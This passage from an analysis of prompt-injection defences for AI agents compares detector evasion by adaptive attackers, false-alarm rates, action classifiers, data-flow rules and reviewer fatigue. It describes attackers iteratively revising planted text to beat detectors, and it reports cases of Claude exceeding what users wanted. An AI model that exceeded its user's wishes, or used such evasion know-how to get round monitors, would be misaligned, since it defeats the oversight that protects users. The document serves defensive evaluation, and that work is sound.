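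The two accounts are compatible. Attackers do plant serious requests, and neither account documents a victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

The scans suggest that even a perfect detector of instructions to AI would often interrupt safe work. For example, Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces. If an assistant were summarising that article for a security team, the detector would flag the page, but holding it would protect nobody. A search for familiar phrases would also miss a careful attack such as the EchoLeak email.

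A detector can warn the agent instead of holding the page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans what the coding agent reads and, when a passage looks like an injection, adds a warning to the context before the agent continues. A false alarm then causes the user little trouble. But the agent still reads the planted text, so a second check has to examine what the agent does next.

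### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Most published catch rates for injection detectors come from fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 defences against attackers who could learn from each failure. Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for injections. For each simulated office or travel task, an automated search could revise the planted text up to 800 times, using the detector's decision and confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search beat three of the detectors in at least 90 per cent of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71 per cent.

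In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

A real attacker may not see a detector's confidence score, but many detectors are free to download, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. Successful searches against these four detectors, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically needed only 21 to 46 attempts.

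Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated tasks without any attacker or language model, so every result was harmless, and then ran 15 detectors on the results. One set was AgentDojo, a benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used, so the two studies can be compared, although the detector versions may differ slightly.

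| Detector | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed | Honest tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | None |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 60% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 2% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | Not tested |

The first two columns of figures come from Nasr and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last comes from Liu. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent finished only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work but did little to stop attacks.

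PIGuard may have resisted attacks largely because it flags text so easily. Nasr and colleagues doubted that the detectors would keep even their modest protection if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Liu's results support that doubt. When its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of harmless results, PIGuard caught only 2 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks, which weren't adapted to evade it. But it caught 95 per cent at the same false-alarm rate on another benchmark, whose material resembled its training data.

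Many of the false alarms were not caused by wording that reads like an order. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an injection with very high confidence. Protect AI's detector flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary emails and 0.5 per cent of web pages, but 30 per cent of AgentDojo's tool results, apparently because of their format. A company that tested it only on emails would greatly underestimate its false alarm rate on tool results.

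Newer detectors did much better in Liu's tests. The best, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results and 0.7 per cent of the other benchmark's 1,533. With its threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, it caught 82 and 100 per cent of the attacks in the two benchmarks. Those attacks did not adapt to the detector, and Liu expects the catch rates to be lower against an attacker who knew it.

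As a rule of thumb, finding no false alarms in 339 results shows only that the true rate is probably below three in 339, or 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the example company would still face about 900 false holds a day. Some tests also use deliberately difficult material. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) warns that its false-alarm rates come from inputs chosen to provoke mistakes and don't estimate the rates in everyday use.

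Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that operate websites. The attacker could revise a deceptive pop-up over as many as ten rounds. Across 21 combinations of defence and agent type, the attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average. The agents ran on a small open model, and the pop-ups almost always worked on it when it had no defence, so a stronger model might do better.

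None of the text and image detectors in that study raised a false alarm in 60 harmless runs per type of agent, but three of them also missed every one of the original attack pages. Retraining one detector on the study's attack pages let it stop all the attacks, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1 per cent to 39 per cent for one type of agent and 77 per cent for the other. The comparison used the original pages, so an attacker who adapted again might still have got through.

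Current agents with several layers of protection look stronger. The 720 failed attempts against Claude models are an example, but the testers had optimised those attacks against an older Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resisting such attacks is easier for the newer models than resisting an attacker who keeps adjusting to them.

An adaptive attacker lowers the number of true alarms without changing the number of false ones. If the example company's broad trigger caught 10 per cent of hijacks instead of 90, its reviewers would find one hijack a day among the same 1,000 false holds.

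### How often honest actions look off-task

Task mismatch depends less on the attacker's wording, because a checker can compare the action with the user's request without reading the planted text. The checker also doesn't have to flag every detour, since an action can be slow or unsuccessful and still count as on-task under the definition in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's task, on harmless pages. It raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with agents that could read a page's elements, and in 5 of 60 with agents that saw only the screen. They replaced DeAction's usual model with a small one, so the original version might do better. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against the guard in 74 and 88 per cent of runs.

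An alarm can correctly flag an agent straying from its task even when there is no attacker. *AgentTracer* reports a test of its intent check on 100 records of agents working with no injection present. The check flagged 38 of 394 steps. The researchers reviewed the flags and found that 25 marked real departures from the user's task. The other 13 were mistakes, or 3.5 per cent of the legitimate steps. For someone looking for hijacks, however, all 38 would be false alarms.

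The lowest published rate comes from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an action may go ahead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the tools return, so text planted in a tool's output can't influence it directly. Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. A quick first check blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4 per cent.

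This raised the share of invented data thefts that the classifier missed from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent. The full system also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In those misses, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

At 0.4 per cent, the example company would get 400 false blocks a day. That would be too many for a person to review, but in auto mode the agent gets the refusal first and usually finds another way to do the task. A person gets involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Because a false block usually just leads to a retry, a rate of 0.4 per cent is much more tolerable here than it would be for a queue of emails waiting for approval.

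Anthropic's staff may also use the agent differently from other people. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those refusals were mistaken. It reports that the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent in the version it hardened after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, but it doesn't give a new false-alarm rate for that version.

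### What data-flow rules cost

Data-flow rules, such as the labels that could have stopped the GitHub agent's pull request, don't need to recognise an attack, but they also block any legitimate work that combines the same kinds of data.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent asks for approval during ordinary work. It tests a tool that tracks what the agent's commands read and asks for approval only when a result would break a rule. The comparison is a permissive setup that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. On 17 office-style tasks, each run three times, approval requests per completed task fell from 6.7 with the permissive setup to 1.2 with the tool, and the share of runs completed fell from 96 to 88 per cent. On a programming benchmark, requests fell from 9.7 to 0.4 and completion from 78 to 68 per cent.

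The office tasks show where the remaining cost falls.

| Data the task needed | Runs completed with an approver | Requests per completed run | Runs completed without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted data, or untrusted data that was all public | 24 of 24 | 0 | 24 of 24 |
| Untrusted data and private data | 21 of 27 | 2.5 | 6 of 27 |

All the interruptions came from tasks that combined untrusted text with private data, as in EchoLeak and the GitHub case. If one in 10,000 of these tasks were hijacked, people would see about 25,000 harmless requests for every hijacked task.

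The approver in this experiment was a program that always made the right decision. No attack succeeded with its help. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request was about the attack itself. An approver who had already answered 25,000 harmless requests would probably do worse.

These rules also tend to become stricter as a task goes on, because the label on anything private that the agent reads carries over to everything it produces afterwards. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. When agents had to pass information through one another, unnecessary labels hindered longer tasks more than shorter ones, over a range of 4 to 20 tool calls. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents helped, but no arrangement fully prevented the spread.

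One remedy is to let a temporary copy of the agent read the risky material and return only a tightly limited answer, so the main session keeps its permissions. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) built a system that can do this. It kept 64 to 91 per cent of the agent's usefulness, depending on the test, and they saw no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. The answer can still be false, since planted text might make the copy choose the wrong option from an allowed list.

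*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives a more encouraging estimate, from a simulation, for a rule that sends actions influenced by untrusted data to a human reviewer. The rule led to 0.57 reviews per honest task and lowered completion by only 0.8 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 23 to 9 per cent. These results depend on the researchers' assumption about how well the reviewer would perform. Kim and colleagues' figures are better evidence of the effect on ordinary work because their agents actually did the tasks.

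### How often people approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. People can approve prompts this often without being careless. At the example company, 99 per cent of the broad trigger's holds are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them.

Better evidence comes from the experiment in which most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic, they blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people might take more care with their own files. The decline during a session still fits the idea that a long run of harmless prompts wears down attention.

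Those rates reverse the ranking of the two triggers at the example company if one person reviews every hold. With the broad trigger, the reviewer would see nine hijacks a day among about 1,000 prompts and, at 5 per cent, stop one roughly every two days. With the narrow trigger, the reviewer would see six hijacks among 26 prompts and, at 17 per cent, stop about one a day. That is twice as many, even though the narrow trigger catches fewer. If the company spread the prompts over hundreds of employees, they would miss fewer of the hijacks caught by the broad trigger, since few employees would reach 50 prompts.

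Many people avoid permission prompts, as Invariant Labs claimed in the GitHub case. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, which can run almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of the plans for their quality rather than their safety. But a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't, and a hold that showed the recipient and the private file might get similar attention.

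### Signals without a published rate

Only instruction-like text and task mismatch appear to have their own published false-alarm rates for AI agents. The missing rate matters less for the login anomaly, which fired in very few of the hijacks. Ordinary work could set off the other six signals in many ways.

| Signal with no published rate | Ordinary work that would set it off |
|---|---|
| Outside author | Answering a customer's email with help from the customer's file |
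| Private-data read | Opening a contract that the user forgot to mention |
| New destination | Writing to a new client |
| Private data leaving | Quoting a price from an internal list |
| Uncited source | Giving an answer that cites three of the four texts behind it |
| Abnormal pattern | Preparing the first annual report after months of short summaries |

The studies of data-flow rules measure some of these signals together, so they don't show how often each would fire alone. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) comes close to measuring one signal, a private-data read followed by an outgoing message. It tested a detector for planted memories on harmless sessions in which agents recalled a deadline or a contact and then emailed the team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent looked something up before sending.

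Those steps are the same in honest and hijacked sessions, and only the recipient differs. Some models habitually look things up first, so a company's false alarms could jump after it changes models, even though its employees' work hasn't changed.

The recipient is therefore worth checking, but a consultant who writes to strangers every day would set off the new-destination signal far more often than a payroll clerk, so a single published rate wouldn't fit both. Liu recommends testing detectors on the agent's own tool results. A company could test its other triggers in a similar way by running them on past records, without delaying any work.

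Because hijacks are so rare, nearly every alarm in such a test would be false, and the company could estimate the false-alarm rate well without identifying the few real ones. About 15,000 ordinary actions without an alarm would show that a trigger's false-alarm rate is probably below 0.02 per cent. The example company's assistants take that many actions in less than four hours. The test works only if the company has logged the data the trigger uses.
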